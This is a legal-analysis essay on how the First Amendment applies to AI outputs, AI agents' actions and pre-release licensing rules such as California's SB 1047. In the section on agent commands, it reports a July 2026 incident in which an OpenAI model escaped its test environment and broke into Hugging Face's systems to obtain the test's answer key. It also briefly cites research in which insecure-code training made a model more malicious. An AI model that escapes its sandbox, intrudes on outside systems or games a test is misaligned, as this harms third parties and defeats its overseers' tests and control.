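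### Is listening a weaker right?

Salib agrees that listeners have rights in AI outputs, but argues that these rights are weak when the speaker has none, and that the government then needs only a genuine and legitimate reason for its rule. He relies on *Mandel* and compares it with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), in which the government tried to deport a union organiser who had published communist literature. The Supreme Court sided with Bridges, who had First Amendment rights because he lived in the United States. Both cases concerned immigration, so Salib concludes that the speaker's status explains the different results.

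The comparison does not rule out Sunstein's explanation that *Mandel* depended on the government's special power to exclude foreigners. That power is much stronger at the border than over people already living in the country. The Supreme Court also decided *Bridges* by reading the deportation statute narrowly, as Salib acknowledges. The Court has since applied *Mandel*'s lenient standard in other disputes over entry, including *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the travel ban case.

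Salib's other main example is a prison case, *Pell v. Procunier* (1974). California had stopped journalists from choosing particular prisoners for face-to-face interviews, because prisoners who became celebrities had caused disciplinary trouble, and the Supreme Court accepted that reason. However, courts defer to prison officials about many things, and in the same year the Court ruled against the censorship of prisoners' letters in *Procunier v. Martinez*. Salib sets *Martinez* aside because, he says, the prisoners kept their own right to write. But Volokh and colleagues quote the Court's later explanation that it had not needed to assess the prisoners' rights, because censorship equally infringed the rights of the people they wrote to. The Court has since limited *Martinez* to outgoing mail. The case is also not purely about listening, since the correspondents were writers as well as readers.

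He also sets *Lamont* aside as a case about privacy and compelled speech, because the law made readers of communist material identify themselves. That was part of the harm. But the Court found the burden of having to request the material too great, even though addressees who asked could still read all of it, and a flat ban on delivery would have burdened them more.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, finds a different limit on listeners' rights in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), which upheld a ban on campaign spending by certain noncitizens even though American voters might have wanted to hear from them. Volokh and colleagues reply that special rules apply to foreigners in elections, and that *Lamont* still protects Americans who read foreign propaganda.

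The cases do not set a single low standard for restrictions on listening. The government won at the border and in prisons, where it has unusual power, and lost in cases about mail and advertising. *TikTok* is hard to fit to Salib's theory. The company and its users listed receiving information among the activities that the act burdened, and the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny, not the standard from *Mandel*. However, many of those users also posted videos, and the Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. Volokh and colleagues have no holding to support full protection of AI text for its readers' sake. *Bellotti* comes closest, but in that case people at the bank decided what to say.

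### Is there anything to receive?

Atkinson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that users cannot have a First Amendment right to receive a model's output if that output is not speech. *Unsettled Law* (2024) presents the same reasoning as a possibility. Without speech there would be no speaker and therefore no receiver, and the government would have wide latitude to regulate.

The precedents do not directly address this objection. Foreign governments, companies and Belgian Marxists may lack some or all First Amendment rights, but people wrote their pamphlets and lectures. *Lamont* shows that listeners can have rights when the speaker has none, though not that they can have them when there is no speaker. A judge who accepted Atkinson and colleagues' view of intent could therefore reject the listeners' claim without contradicting any of these cases.

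Volokh and colleagues think a communication's value to its audience is enough for First Amendment protection. On its own, that idea is too broad, because people also learn from clouds and tree rings. Dobson Santiago would ask whether the output carried meaning to the user, which is narrower but still leaves much to decide. The best reason to distinguish a chatbot's answer from a cloud is that developers built the chatbot to produce language people understand, and the answer responds to a user's question. A reader can agree with the answer, check it or argue with it.

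Salib sides with the free-speech scholars on this point. Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik had argued that AI outputs contain no ideas or views because models only imitate the statistics of their training data. Salib thinks research on what models can do has refuted the strongest form of that claim. He says that however a model works internally, a reader can get a scientific hypothesis or a political argument from its output, as she could from a foreign academic. He therefore treats outputs as speech within the scope of the First Amendment, although the speaker has no rights.

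Listener rights could also extend too far. Nearly every rule on a chatbot affects some text that a user might want, so a company might use its customers' rights to resist ordinary consumer protection. Dobson Santiago would protect the ideas and information that reach the user, but not a system's functional design, such as a lack of age checks. He admits that the two can overlap. If a chatbot holds a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the design defect is the language itself.

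### Writing with a machine

The right to create does not depend on whether an output is speech when it first appears. Volokh and colleagues compare AI to a camera. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to film police officers in public. A camera is not a speaker, but its footage lets the person filming tell others what happened. Similarly, an AI user chooses a prompt, then edits and publishes the result, or starts her own research from a summary. Volokh and colleagues add that the "press" in the First Amendment was a new technology for speaking.

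Salib agrees that a user who adopts AI text makes it her own speech, but he doesn't think it is hers when the model generates it. If Amber asks her friend Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo, he says, the poem is Betty's, and so is any mistake about the recipe. That is still true if Amber asks for a "sensuous" haiku. Even a co-author contributes her own ideas, which the other writer can accept or reject. On this view, a law that limits what a model may generate restricts a source of material for the user, not her speech.

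This is fair as an account of authorship, but a right to use a tool doesn't require that what the tool produces be the user's speech from the start. A person filming the police, for example, doesn't write what the officers say. Mark similarly observes that a person's speech is still speech when made with an unpredictable tool, though he worries that users will have less control as models become more capable.

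The remaining dispute is over the level of protection. Volokh and colleagues say that tools for speech deserve the same full protection as the internet. Salib classes AI as a speech-facilitating tool, like campsites, loudspeakers and television cables, and expects intermediate scrutiny to apply. His example is a performance artist who spends a month speaking only the words that a language model feeds into her earpiece. The model's outputs are the medium of her art, though they don't express her thoughts.

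The recording cases partly support him. In *ACLU of Illinois v. Alvarez* (2012), a federal appeals court applied intermediate scrutiny to an eavesdropping law that covered recordings of police officers at work. It still found the law probably unconstitutional, so the government can lose under intermediate scrutiny.

Salib goes too far when he groups paper and ink, without qualification, with tools whose regulation gets a milder First Amendment test. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that publications used, because it singled out the press. The milder test applies when a law covers tools for reasons unrelated to speech, or when a special feature of a medium explains the different treatment, as the Court found with cable television in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994). A frontier AI law singles out one kind of tool, so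 its defenders would have to point to a special danger, such as help with biological weapons, and show that the rule addresses it.

### Two laws compared

If Congress forbade AI models to criticise the federal government, a voter who asked whether a new tariff would raise prices would get only the points in the tariff's favour. She would lose information as a listener, and if she were writing a pamphlet against the tariff, she would also lose research help that the tariff's supporters would still have.

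Volokh and colleagues condemn such laws because readers have a right to hear the arguments. Salib finds them harder to condemn, since *Mandel* upheld the exclusion of a speaker under a statute aimed at communist advocacy. But he doubts that *Mandel* extends beyond immigration and national security, and writes that viewpoint-based limits seem "especially pernicious" even when only listening is at stake. His analysis of tools leads to the same result, because intermediate scrutiny requires an interest unrelated to suppressing expression. Such laws are also harder to condemn under Atkinson and colleagues' theory. If outputs are not speech and users have no speech to receive, the voter must rely on her right to create or on the government's motive.

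Suppose Congress requires developers to test their most capable models before release, and to hold back any model that gives testers substantial help in making a biological weapon. The law would not forbid users to ask or publish anything, and a model that passed could still criticise anyone. If officials had to approve the test results, the law would also raise the separate problem of permits.

Salib thinks a law of this kind should survive. Under his listening standard, preventing mass death is plainly a legitimate reason, and the rule is less political than the one in *Mandel*. If outputs are treated as tools, he relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a zoning law for adult cinemas, although officials had to know what the films were, because the city's stated concern was crime near the cinemas rather than the films' ideas. Salib reads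 the case to mean that a test may refer to what a model writes if the purpose is to prevent physical harm.

*Renton* is an imperfect fit. The city only restricted where the cinemas could operate, whereas a model that fails the test cannot be released to anyone. The harm also arises differently, because weapon instructions do damage when someone understands and follows them. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an audience's reaction to speech is not a content-neutral reason for a rule. A free-speech scholar could therefore accept that the testing law serves a compelling interest and still insist on strict scrutiny. Sunstein counts a general pause or a flat ban on certain kinds of AI as content-neutral, but a test for one subject is not clearly content-neutral.

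The choice of standard would matter most for outputs near the boundary of what the test prohibits. Salib thinks an effective law needs a safety margin, which would cover instructions for tear gas or rat poison as well as nerve agents. Under his standard for listeners, Congress could probably include that margin. Under strict scrutiny, it would have to show that a narrower test would not work. The margin would also block answers to people with good reason to ask, such as a pest controller asking about rat poison, and that would count against the law. Even intermediate scrutiny would pose some difficulty, since Salib himself advises regulators to target material help with especially dangerous compounds and leave chemistry education alone.

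Whether a testing law is constitutional also depends on what the test measures. If Congress required developers to withhold any model that could persuade people to distrust federal agencies, the law would in effect ban criticism, and Salib would object, as would Volokh and colleagues. They would probably disagree again over a test for false statements. Salib expects rules against false and deceptive outputs to survive if officials police facts and not opinions, since false statements do little for a listener who is looking for the truth. Volokh and colleagues would probably ask who decides what is false, especially when users ask the model about the government.

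## Dangerous instructions and actions taken by AI agents

Even if a court holds that the First Amendment covers a chatbot's answers, the government may still punish some of them. Lyons, who favours wide coverage, notes that incitement, true threats, obscenity and defamation have no protection when a chatbot produces them, although a plaintiff may have trouble showing who the speaker is and whether that person is at fault. Volokh also thinks the existing exceptions apply to AI output. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein doubt that outputs are anyone's expression, but they argue in their Lawfare article that even if a court disagreed, the hazardous capabilities that California's SB 1047 addressed would "almost certainly" count as speech integral to crime or as material help to foreign terrorists.

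These writers therefore agree that the exceptions apply to AI but disagree about how far they reach. Most are hard to apply because they depend on what a speaker intended or knew. A language model has no intentions that the law recognises, its developer has usually not seen its answer, and a user with a criminal purpose did not write that answer.

### Incitement

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a filmed rally of taking revenge on the government. A state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

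The incitement rule suits a speaker in front of an angry crowd. It rarely fits a request for technical help, because an answer about growing a pathogen doesn't urge anyone to act, and the work would take weeks or months. It fits better when a chatbot encourages an agitated user to attack somebody that night. Even then, someone must have intended the violence, and the developer normally did not. The exception can therefore cover some AI outputs, but it is of little use against the most severe risks.

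### Instructions for committing a crime

Governments have done better with the exception for speech integral to criminal conduct. The exception dates to *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union of ice peddlers picketed a wholesaler to make it stop selling to non-members, an arrangement that state law forbade. The Supreme Court upheld an order against the picketing because the First Amendment does not protect words that form part of a crime. In a survey of the exception summarised in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Volokh stresses that the speech must help to cause or threaten some other illegal act. A legislature cannot make the speech itself a crime and then call it integral to that crime. The Court's reference in *Chiles* to "separately unlawful conduct" supports this limit.

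Appeals courts have applied the exception to people who teach others how to break the law. In 1982 the Ninth Circuit rejected a First Amendment defence from a man who sold mail-order instructions for making illegal drugs to customers he never met. Several courts upheld convictions of tax protesters who told audiences how to file false returns. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), Judge Anthony Kennedy, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the jury had to consider the First Amendment on the charges where one such speaker had criticised the tax laws as unfair in general terms, but not on those where he had helped people prepare false returns.

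A chatbot conversation can move between these two kinds of speech within a minute. A user may ask a chatbot why some people think the income tax is unlawful, then ask it to prepare a return with invented deductions. *Freeman* suggests that a court should judge each answer separately.

The closest case on manuals for severe crimes is the Fourth Circuit's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997). Paladin Press published *Hit Man*, a guide for contract killers. A man who had bought it murdered three people in Maryland, following many of its instructions, and the victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting him. To get a ruling on the First Amendment alone, Paladin agreed to treat as true that it had intended criminals to use the book and had assisted these murders. The court held that the First Amendment does not bar such a suit, at least where the publisher has the specific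 purpose of assisting the crime and offers more than abstract advocacy. It sent the case back for trial, and Paladin settled in 1999.

Apart from the admission, the Fourth Circuit thought a jury could infer the publisher's purpose from the book, which called itself an instruction book on murder and urged hesitant readers to go through with it. But the judges also wrote that the First Amendment might sometimes bar liability when a publisher merely knows, or could foresee, that someone may misuse its information, because they wanted to protect those who publish lawful material to large, mixed audiences. An AI company is much more like those publishers than like Paladin. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* adds that critics have attacked the decision, and that most courts have refused to find liability on less extreme facts.

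Software can also be part of a crime. In *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), the Ninth Circuit upheld convictions over a computer program that helped people record and analyse illegal bets, because the program was too closely tied to the crime for the First Amendment to protect it. A prosecutor could cite the case against someone who sells a model tuned to plan attacks. The case is much less relevant to a general model, which has many lawful uses.

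### Finding a guilty mind

A court that applies these cases to an AI answer has to find a person with the required state of mind, which is easy when that person is the user. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a killing and then commits it is no less liable because a machine wrote the advice.

The developer's liability is a much harder question. Volokh calls the protection of accurate but "crime-facilitating" speech difficult and unresolved, and would treat AI companies like ordinary publishers. If the law may reach only those who distribute such speech on purpose, a company is liable only if the employees responsible for the software were deliberately trying to promote crime. He thinks liability for knowing distribution is possible. He doubts that negligence will be enough, since lower courts have been sceptical of negligence claims when third parties cause the physical harm.

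Courts have also been reluctant to impose liability for careless errors in books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate a poisonous species and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. FIRE would treat general information from a chatbot the same way.

If knowledge is enough, the next question is what the developer has to know. A 1999 federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction, either intending that the information be used for a federal crime of violence or knowing that the particular recipient intends to use it that way. Employees do not read most chatbot conversations, so a user may type out a complete plan and get help with it before anyone at the company could know. If an automatic monitor sends the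 conversation to an employee and the company then does nothing, the case against the company is much stronger.

General awareness of danger is probably not enough to make an AI developer liable for aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies under a federal terrorism law, because ISIS used their services and their algorithms recommended its posts. The Supreme Court found the connection between the companies' ordinary features and the attack too weak. It interpreted the statute and did not decide a First Amendment question, but *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* combines the ruling with *Rice* and concludes that AI developers will be liable for aiding and abetting only in extreme cases. The paper's best candidate for liability is a company that tells the people who rate its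 model's answers to reward helpfulness to every request, however criminal. Another is an outsider who deliberately retrains a model for harm.

Developers know things that Twitter did not, because many test their models for dangerous abilities before release. A company may therefore have a document showing that its model gives substantial help with a weapon. FIRE accepts that repeated warnings could strengthen a claim that the harm was foreseeable, though it still thinks free-speech concerns weigh against creating a duty. Such a document would show that the company knew what its model could do, but not that it knew of any particular attacker, so it would probably fall short under *Taamneh*. A legislature could try a standard of recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a serious risk. The Supreme Court accepted that standard for true threats in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), but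 a court would have to extend it to instructions. Lawmakers would also need to require the tests, or companies would have a reason not to run them.

### Aid to terrorist organisations

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a group that the government has designated as a foreign terrorist organisation. This includes training and expert advice as well as money and weapons. In 2004 Congress defined training as teaching "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", according to the Justice Department's petition to the Supreme Court, *United States v. Humanitarian Law Project*. *The Supreme Court, Material Support, and the Lasting Impact of Holder* explains that expert advice counts only if it draws on scientific, technical or other specialised knowledge.

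The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to support the peaceful activities of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated group, partly by teaching it to use international law to settle disputes. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the project. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* describes national security as the compelling interest behind the ruling. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that even peaceful support frees up resources for violence and helps make a group look legitimate, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A defendant must know that the group is designated or engages in terrorism, but need not want to further its violence.

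That mental state is easier to prove than the purpose in *Rice*, which makes the law attractive as a model for AI rules. But the law depends on a relationship with a particular group. The Court read it to cover help that a person gives to the group or coordinates with it, and said it was not approving limits on independent speech. A company that answers millions of anonymous users isn't coordinating with a terrorist group merely because a member opens an account. The company would risk liability if it learned that the customer was a member and kept serving him. The law doesn't cover help to an attacker who belongs to no group.

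Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein list aid to terrorist groups among the kinds of speech that the Court considers low-value or very dangerous. *Holder* only partly supports that classification. The justices accepted that the lessons were speech, applied a more demanding test than O'Brien's, and found that the law passed it. The case is therefore useful for AI regulation as an example of a content-based law surviving close review. The law survived partly because the Court let Congress act to prevent harm without proof that a particular lesson would lead to an attack. The Court's point about legitimacy does not carry over to AI, since a chatbot's answer to a member of a terrorist group does not make the group seem more legitimate.

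### Punishing an answer and removing the ability to give it

Each exception applies to a particular exchange, such as selling a manual to killers or teaching a designated terrorist group. A rule requiring that a model be unable to give certain answers applies to every user, before anyone has asked. The same paragraph about a pathogen may be part of a crime when an attacker receives it and ordinary education when a vaccine researcher does. An exception that covers giving it to the attacker cannot by itself justify withholding it from the researcher. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which struck down a ban on virtual child pornography, the Supreme Court said that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

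Supporters of capability rules can answer that such a rule doesn't punish anyone for speaking, so it needs no guilty mind. It can also prevent a harm that a later trial could not repair. Preventing that harm is a good reason for the rule, but a judge would consider it when applying intermediate or strict scrutiny, after deciding that no exception settles the case. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein rely mainly on intermediate scrutiny. Their "almost certainly" goes too far, because a capability is not an utterance with a speaker, a recipient and a purpose.

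Free-speech advocates worry most that such rules would make AI developers too cautious. Barthold relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court threw out a bookseller's conviction for having an obscene book in his shop. The book had no protection, but a seller liable for the contents of every book will stock fewer of them, and the public will lose access to lawful books too. FIRE thinks AI developers face even stronger pressure, because they can't review their models' answers in advance and may block whole subjects instead.

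Barthold's example is a New York bill that would forbid chatbots to give substantive advice in licensed professions such as medicine and law. He says it would discourage chatbots from explaining a statute or surveying treatments for a disease. The bill shows the risk of careless drafting, but because it concerns professional licences, it is weak evidence about a rule limited to mass-casualty weapons. Such a rule could still overreach in biology, because a student of infectious disease and a would-be attacker may begin with the same questions. A statute could borrow the terrorism law's distinction between general knowledge and a specific skill, and require developers to withhold only detailed practical help. That would still hinder scientists somewhat, because laboratory work consists largely of specific skills.

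How much scientists lose depends on the method a developer uses. It can leave material out of the training data, which removes the knowledge for every user, though the datasets are too large for anyone to check by hand. It can also train the model to refuse, or filter its answers, and relax these limits for scientists whose identity and work it has checked. Refusals and filters are less secure. In 2024 Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote that no reliable method could stop users from getting around a model's safeguards, and concluded that a developer whose model failed a safety test would have to control requests in some other way or shelve the model. A law that requires models to be completely unable to provide the material pushes developers towards the method that restricts scientists most, and a challenger would say that the government had passed over a narrower one. The government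 would need evidence that supervised access had failed or would fail.

FIRE wants officials to start by enforcing existing laws against people who misuse AI. That approach works well for tax fraud but is weak against an attack intended to kill thousands, because prosecution comes too late for the victims and the attacker may not survive to face it.

### When the output is a command

*AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* defines an AI agent by its ability to "independently pursue relatively long and complex sequences of actions towards a goal". The underlying model still produces text. A program around it finds the commands in that text and carries them out, for example by starting other software, logging in to an account or sending a payment. The results go back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats. A developer might therefore argue that a command has the same claim to First Amendment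 protection as an answer in a chat window, since the model produces both in the same way.

The argument that an agent's commands are protected speech because they are written fails for most commands. Someone who types a stolen password into a bank's computer has also written something, but the law punishes the unauthorised entry, whatever the person meant to express. The court in *Corley* held that the First Amendment covers code because a skilled reader can learn something from it, and that reason does not apply to a command that an agent sends straight to a machine. Laws against unauthorised access would apply in the same way to a person, a simple script or an agent.

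Commentators who usually disagree largely agree that an AI agent's actions can be treated as conduct rather than speech. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* treats an agent's writing and spreading of malware as conduct under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The law firm Baker McKenzie writes that agents "pull AI from content into conduct". FIRE says the First Amendment may offer less protection when liability targets what a system does rather than what it says.

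Some actions that AI agents take are expressive. The Supreme Court gives political donations some First Amendment protection, so an agent that sends $50 to a candidate on its user's instructions is carrying out the user's expression. Moving money out of a stranger's account is not protected expression.

Suppose a common file-sharing program has a flaw that lets outsiders read private files. A model writes an explanation of the flaw for a security newsletter. The explanation informs the engineers who must repair the program and the customers who rely on it, and it is protected unless someone distributes it with the kind of purpose that the instruction cases require. The model then writes a short program that demonstrates the flaw. When researchers share the demonstration program, it has a good claim to First Amendment coverage under *Corley* and the Third Circuit's test, although the government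 may regulate what it does. An agent then runs that program against a hospital's files without permission. The hospital's complaint is that someone entered its system, and it would be the same even if no one had read the code. If the hospital had hired the agent's operator to test its security, the same command would be lawful because the hospital had permitted it.

In July 2026, during an internal test of cyber abilities with reduced safeguards, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, reached the internet and broke into outside systems to find the answer key to the test, according to FIRE. The target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FIRE seems right that ordinary tort law governs the break-in. Hugging Face could allege carelessness without meeting the objection that defeated the mushroom eaters, because the harm came from the model's actions rather than from ideas.

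The federal hacking law generally requires intentional access, so if no person intended an AI agent's break-in, prosecutors may have no one to charge under it. That requirement comes from an ordinary statute, which Congress can amend. Congress could require developers to isolate test machines or limit the accounts that an agent can use, and a court would probably ask only whether the rule was reasonable.

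A requirement that models be unable to break into computers is harder to assess because it could also limit expression. FIRE observes that an agent and a chatbot often run on the same model. Training that removes the skill of exploiting a flaw may also remove the ability to explain it. Lawmakers would reduce that problem by regulating the connection between the model and its tools, for example by requiring human approval before an agent acts on outside systems. The model could then still explain the flaw for a newsletter article.

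The First Amendment can apply to AI agents when they act through speech. It does not protect fraud, such as an agent's false email that tricks a bank clerk, but political messages can be protected. A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a hypothetical campaign worker who gives a swarm of agents only a general goal and has them write, post and improve thousands of messages. The essay argues that she should not receive protection as a speaker because she contributed nothing to any particular message and could not predict what the agents would say. It borrows this test from copyright law, where protection depends on how much a human author contributed to a work.

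Barthold accepts that agents could become so remote from human direction that no person's editorial rights are involved, but he argues that people would still have a right to read what the agents write. His example is Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to each other. If agents used such a site to coordinate a break-in, an order to cut off their channel during the attack would regulate the break-in. If the government later forbade anyone to publish the messages, researchers and journalists would have a strong First Amendment claim.

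## Licensing, approval before release and orders to withdraw a model

A permit rule applies to a developer before its model has answered a question or harmed anyone. Whether that is routine or alarming depends on what the developer wants to release. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and this is not generally considered a limit on the company's speech. If a state required the same approval for a medical textbook, a court would quickly block the rule, even though an error in a textbook can kill a patient.

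In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's ordinance that let the mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on pavements. The Court contrasted it with a building permit law, which applies to a newspaper's printing plant as it does to any factory and seldom helps officials censor. An AI developer's permit to build a data centre for training models resembles the printing plant's permit. Its permit to release a trained model is harder to classify, because people use a model both to get things done and to read what it writes.

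If a judge treats the model as a product, the judge presumes that licensing is lawful, though a developer that is refused a permit can still argue that the agency acted arbitrarily or went beyond what Congress authorised. If the judge treats the model as speech, the judge presumes that licensing is unlawful, and the government has to defend both its reasons for refusing permits and the procedure it uses to decide.

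### The Freedman safeguards

The rules on procedure come from film censorship. Ronald Freedman, a Baltimore exhibitor, showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film, but prosecuted him for skipping the step. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the procedure gave too little protection to films that the board had no right to ban. An exhibitor who lost before the board had to start a lawsuit himself and might wait months for an answer while the film stayed off the screen. The justices required three safeguards:

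1. Within a short period fixed by law, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court, and may hold up the film only as long as a sound decision takes.
2. A judge must rule promptly, so that an official's refusal is never the last word.
3. The government carries the burden of bringing the case and of proving that the film is unprotected.

A permit rule also needs definite standards. In 1963, the Reverend Fred Shuttlesworth helped lead a civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, without a permit. The city's commissioners could refuse a permit on grounds such as public welfare, decency, good order, morals or convenience, which let them refuse anyone they disliked. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969) and said that a permit law affecting speech must have "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

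Later cases relaxed the Freedman rules for some permits. *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) concerned licences for adult businesses. The lead opinion did not require the city to go to court to justify refusing a licence, partly because its officials were not judging particular films and partly because an applicant whose whole business is at stake will usually sue. *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) concerned permits for large gatherings in public parks. The Court held that the Freedman procedures don't apply to a content-neutral permit rule, but that such a rule must still have adequate standards and allow effective court review.

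### Could approval of models survive?

Mark and Scher use these cases to argue that a requirement of approval before release could survive a First Amendment challenge even if models are speech. They expect courts to accept it as an administrative prior restraint if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court and the government must justify each refusal. They add that a content-neutral scheme would need none of these safeguards, which is too broad because *Thomas* kept the requirement of standards.

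Their own proposal, which borrows from aviation, medicine and nuclear power, would require a company to show through extensive testing that its model is safe before releasing it. This conflicts with *Freedman*, which puts the burden of proof on the censor. Congress could avoid the conflict by borrowing from merger control. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait thirty days, and officials who want to stop the deal have to persuade a judge. An AI statute could require a developer to hand over its test results and wait briefly, and require the government to prove the danger in court if it wanted to stop the release. This would be a weaker safeguard than drug approval, because a developer could release its model if officials ran out of time or lacked evidence.

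Delay is a separate problem. A censor can watch a film in two hours, but testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities may take weeks. Mark and Scher acknowledge that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI. A delay that hardly matters to a nuclear reactor's owner could use up much of a model's commercial life. Mark and Scher would also require approval before training, when there is nothing yet for officials or a judge to examine.

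Good procedure also doesn't settle which models the government may refuse to approve. Maryland's censors could lawfully ban only unprotected films, and the *Freedman* safeguards existed to hold them to that limit. If a model's answers are protected, an agency that decides quickly and goes to court at once must still satisfy strict scrutiny when it refuses a model because of the content it can produce. Mark and Scher accept that strict scrutiny applies to tests of biological weapons knowledge and rely on *Holder*, the terrorism case, to argue that the tests satisfy it. They stress that the Supreme Court did not require the government to prove that an attack was imminent. However, *Holder* concerned a criminal ban that an advocacy group challenged before it had been charged, and the Court had no reason to consider a system in which speakers need permission. The case helps to show that the government's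 interest is compelling, but it gives little guidance on licensing.

Mark and Scher also suggest that stopping a model from producing bioweapon instructions is more like banning conduct than banning speech, although they later concede that the instructions would be speech. *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the Supreme Court decided after their paper appeared, makes the suggestion harder to defend. The counsellor who won that case held a Colorado licence, but this did not let the state treat her conversations as conduct. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court had also refused to let states reduce people's speech rights simply by requiring a licence for their work. Congress can license AI developers, but the licence would not by itself give officials control over what the models tell people. A rule on bioweapon instructions would still be easier to defend than Colorado's, which allowed one viewpoint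 and forbade the other.

Critics could object that mandatory tests would alter speech on unrelated subjects. Mark and Scher take this seriously and cite an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it more malicious in unrelated conversations. They answer that a better understanding of models could probably reduce such effects, but that is only a hope. A better answer is that the developer chooses how to make its model pass. If officials test only for detailed help with weapons, and the developer's fix also changes how the model talks about politics, the government has not demanded that change. The objection would have more force if officials knew that every available fix had the same side effect.

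Mark and Scher propose modeling the standards on the companies' own safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they assess severe risks. These frameworks list particular dangers, so they are far more definite than Birmingham's ordinance. But a company can rewrite its framework at any time, so lawmakers would have to put the thresholds into law and keep them up to date.

### California's SB 1047

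The bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024 came close to requiring approval before release, but it did not create a licence. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein defended an earlier version in their Lawfare article, while the legislature was still considering the bill. That version covered models trained with very large amounts of computing power, or with equivalent capabilities, and let developers choose between certification and precautions. Amendments later replaced this choice with a duty of reasonable care. The final text would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and assess the model before release. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon.

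The bill's critics argued that it censored both the weights and the outputs, and its defenders replied that neither is usually anyone's expression. Either way, the bill's structure would have helped California. A developer that judged its model safe could have released it without official approval, and the state would then have had to prove a violation in court. That is punishment after the fact, so the Freedman safeguards would probably not have applied. Paradis's objection would remain, because he would apply strict scrutiny to limits on creating or distributing language models even if they require no permit.

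A challenger could answer that the threat of heavy penalties works much like a licence. No developer can be sure what a jury will call an unreasonable risk, so a cautious one would ask the state's lawyers before releasing a model. Juries decide what is unreasonable in negligence cases, but courts tolerate less vagueness when a law restricts speech. California would have pointed to the narrow definition of critical harm, which left developers no reason to worry about a model that merely gives offensive or mistaken answers.

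The bill would have burdened open releases most. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor requests, add filters and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but it can't do this for copies that others have downloaded. The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. It still banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, however, and an open model has fewer safeguards to reduce that risk. Defenders accept this burden because the bill restricted only models that a developer could not show to be reasonably safe. Critics say the ban penalises one way of publishing.

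In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. He did not rely on the First Amendment, but a lawyer challenging the bill could have made a similar argument about tailoring.

### Is a computing threshold content-neutral?

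The final version of SB 1047 would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual arithmetic steps) at a cost of over $100 million. This threshold refers to no topic or opinion, so on its face it is as neutral as a limit on concert volume.

A neutral trigger limits who has to comply, but the duty it imposes may not be neutral. If crossing the threshold only obliges a developer to register or to secure its computers against theft, regulators never have to consider what the model says. But if the developer must show that the model won't explain how to grow a pathogen, a judge will examine that requirement too and may find it content-based.

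A challenger could also argue that the threshold singles out a few speakers. Minnesota's special tax on paper and ink exempted the first $100,000 worth that each publisher used in a year, so only eleven publishers paid it in 1974. The Supreme Court gave this as a further reason for striking the tax down in *Minneapolis Star*. A computing threshold would also apply to a handful of companies. But the TikTok act named a single company, and the justices still applied intermediate scrutiny because TikTok's size and its ties to a foreign adversary justified treating it differently. Lawmakers who use a computing threshold would therefore need evidence that models trained with more computing power are more dangerous.

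That evidence has weakened because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of training, so a fixed number becomes less accurate each year. To allow for this, the earlier version of SB 1047 also covered models with equivalent capabilities, which would have required someone to compare what models can do. A comparison of general ability would still be neutral as to viewpoint and probably as to subject, but a threshold based on skill at biology or hacking would be less clearly neutral. Intermediate scrutiny doesn't demand a perfect fit, so an imprecise threshold could survive it. Under strict scrutiny, Newsom's point about small models would be a serious problem for the government.

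### The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026

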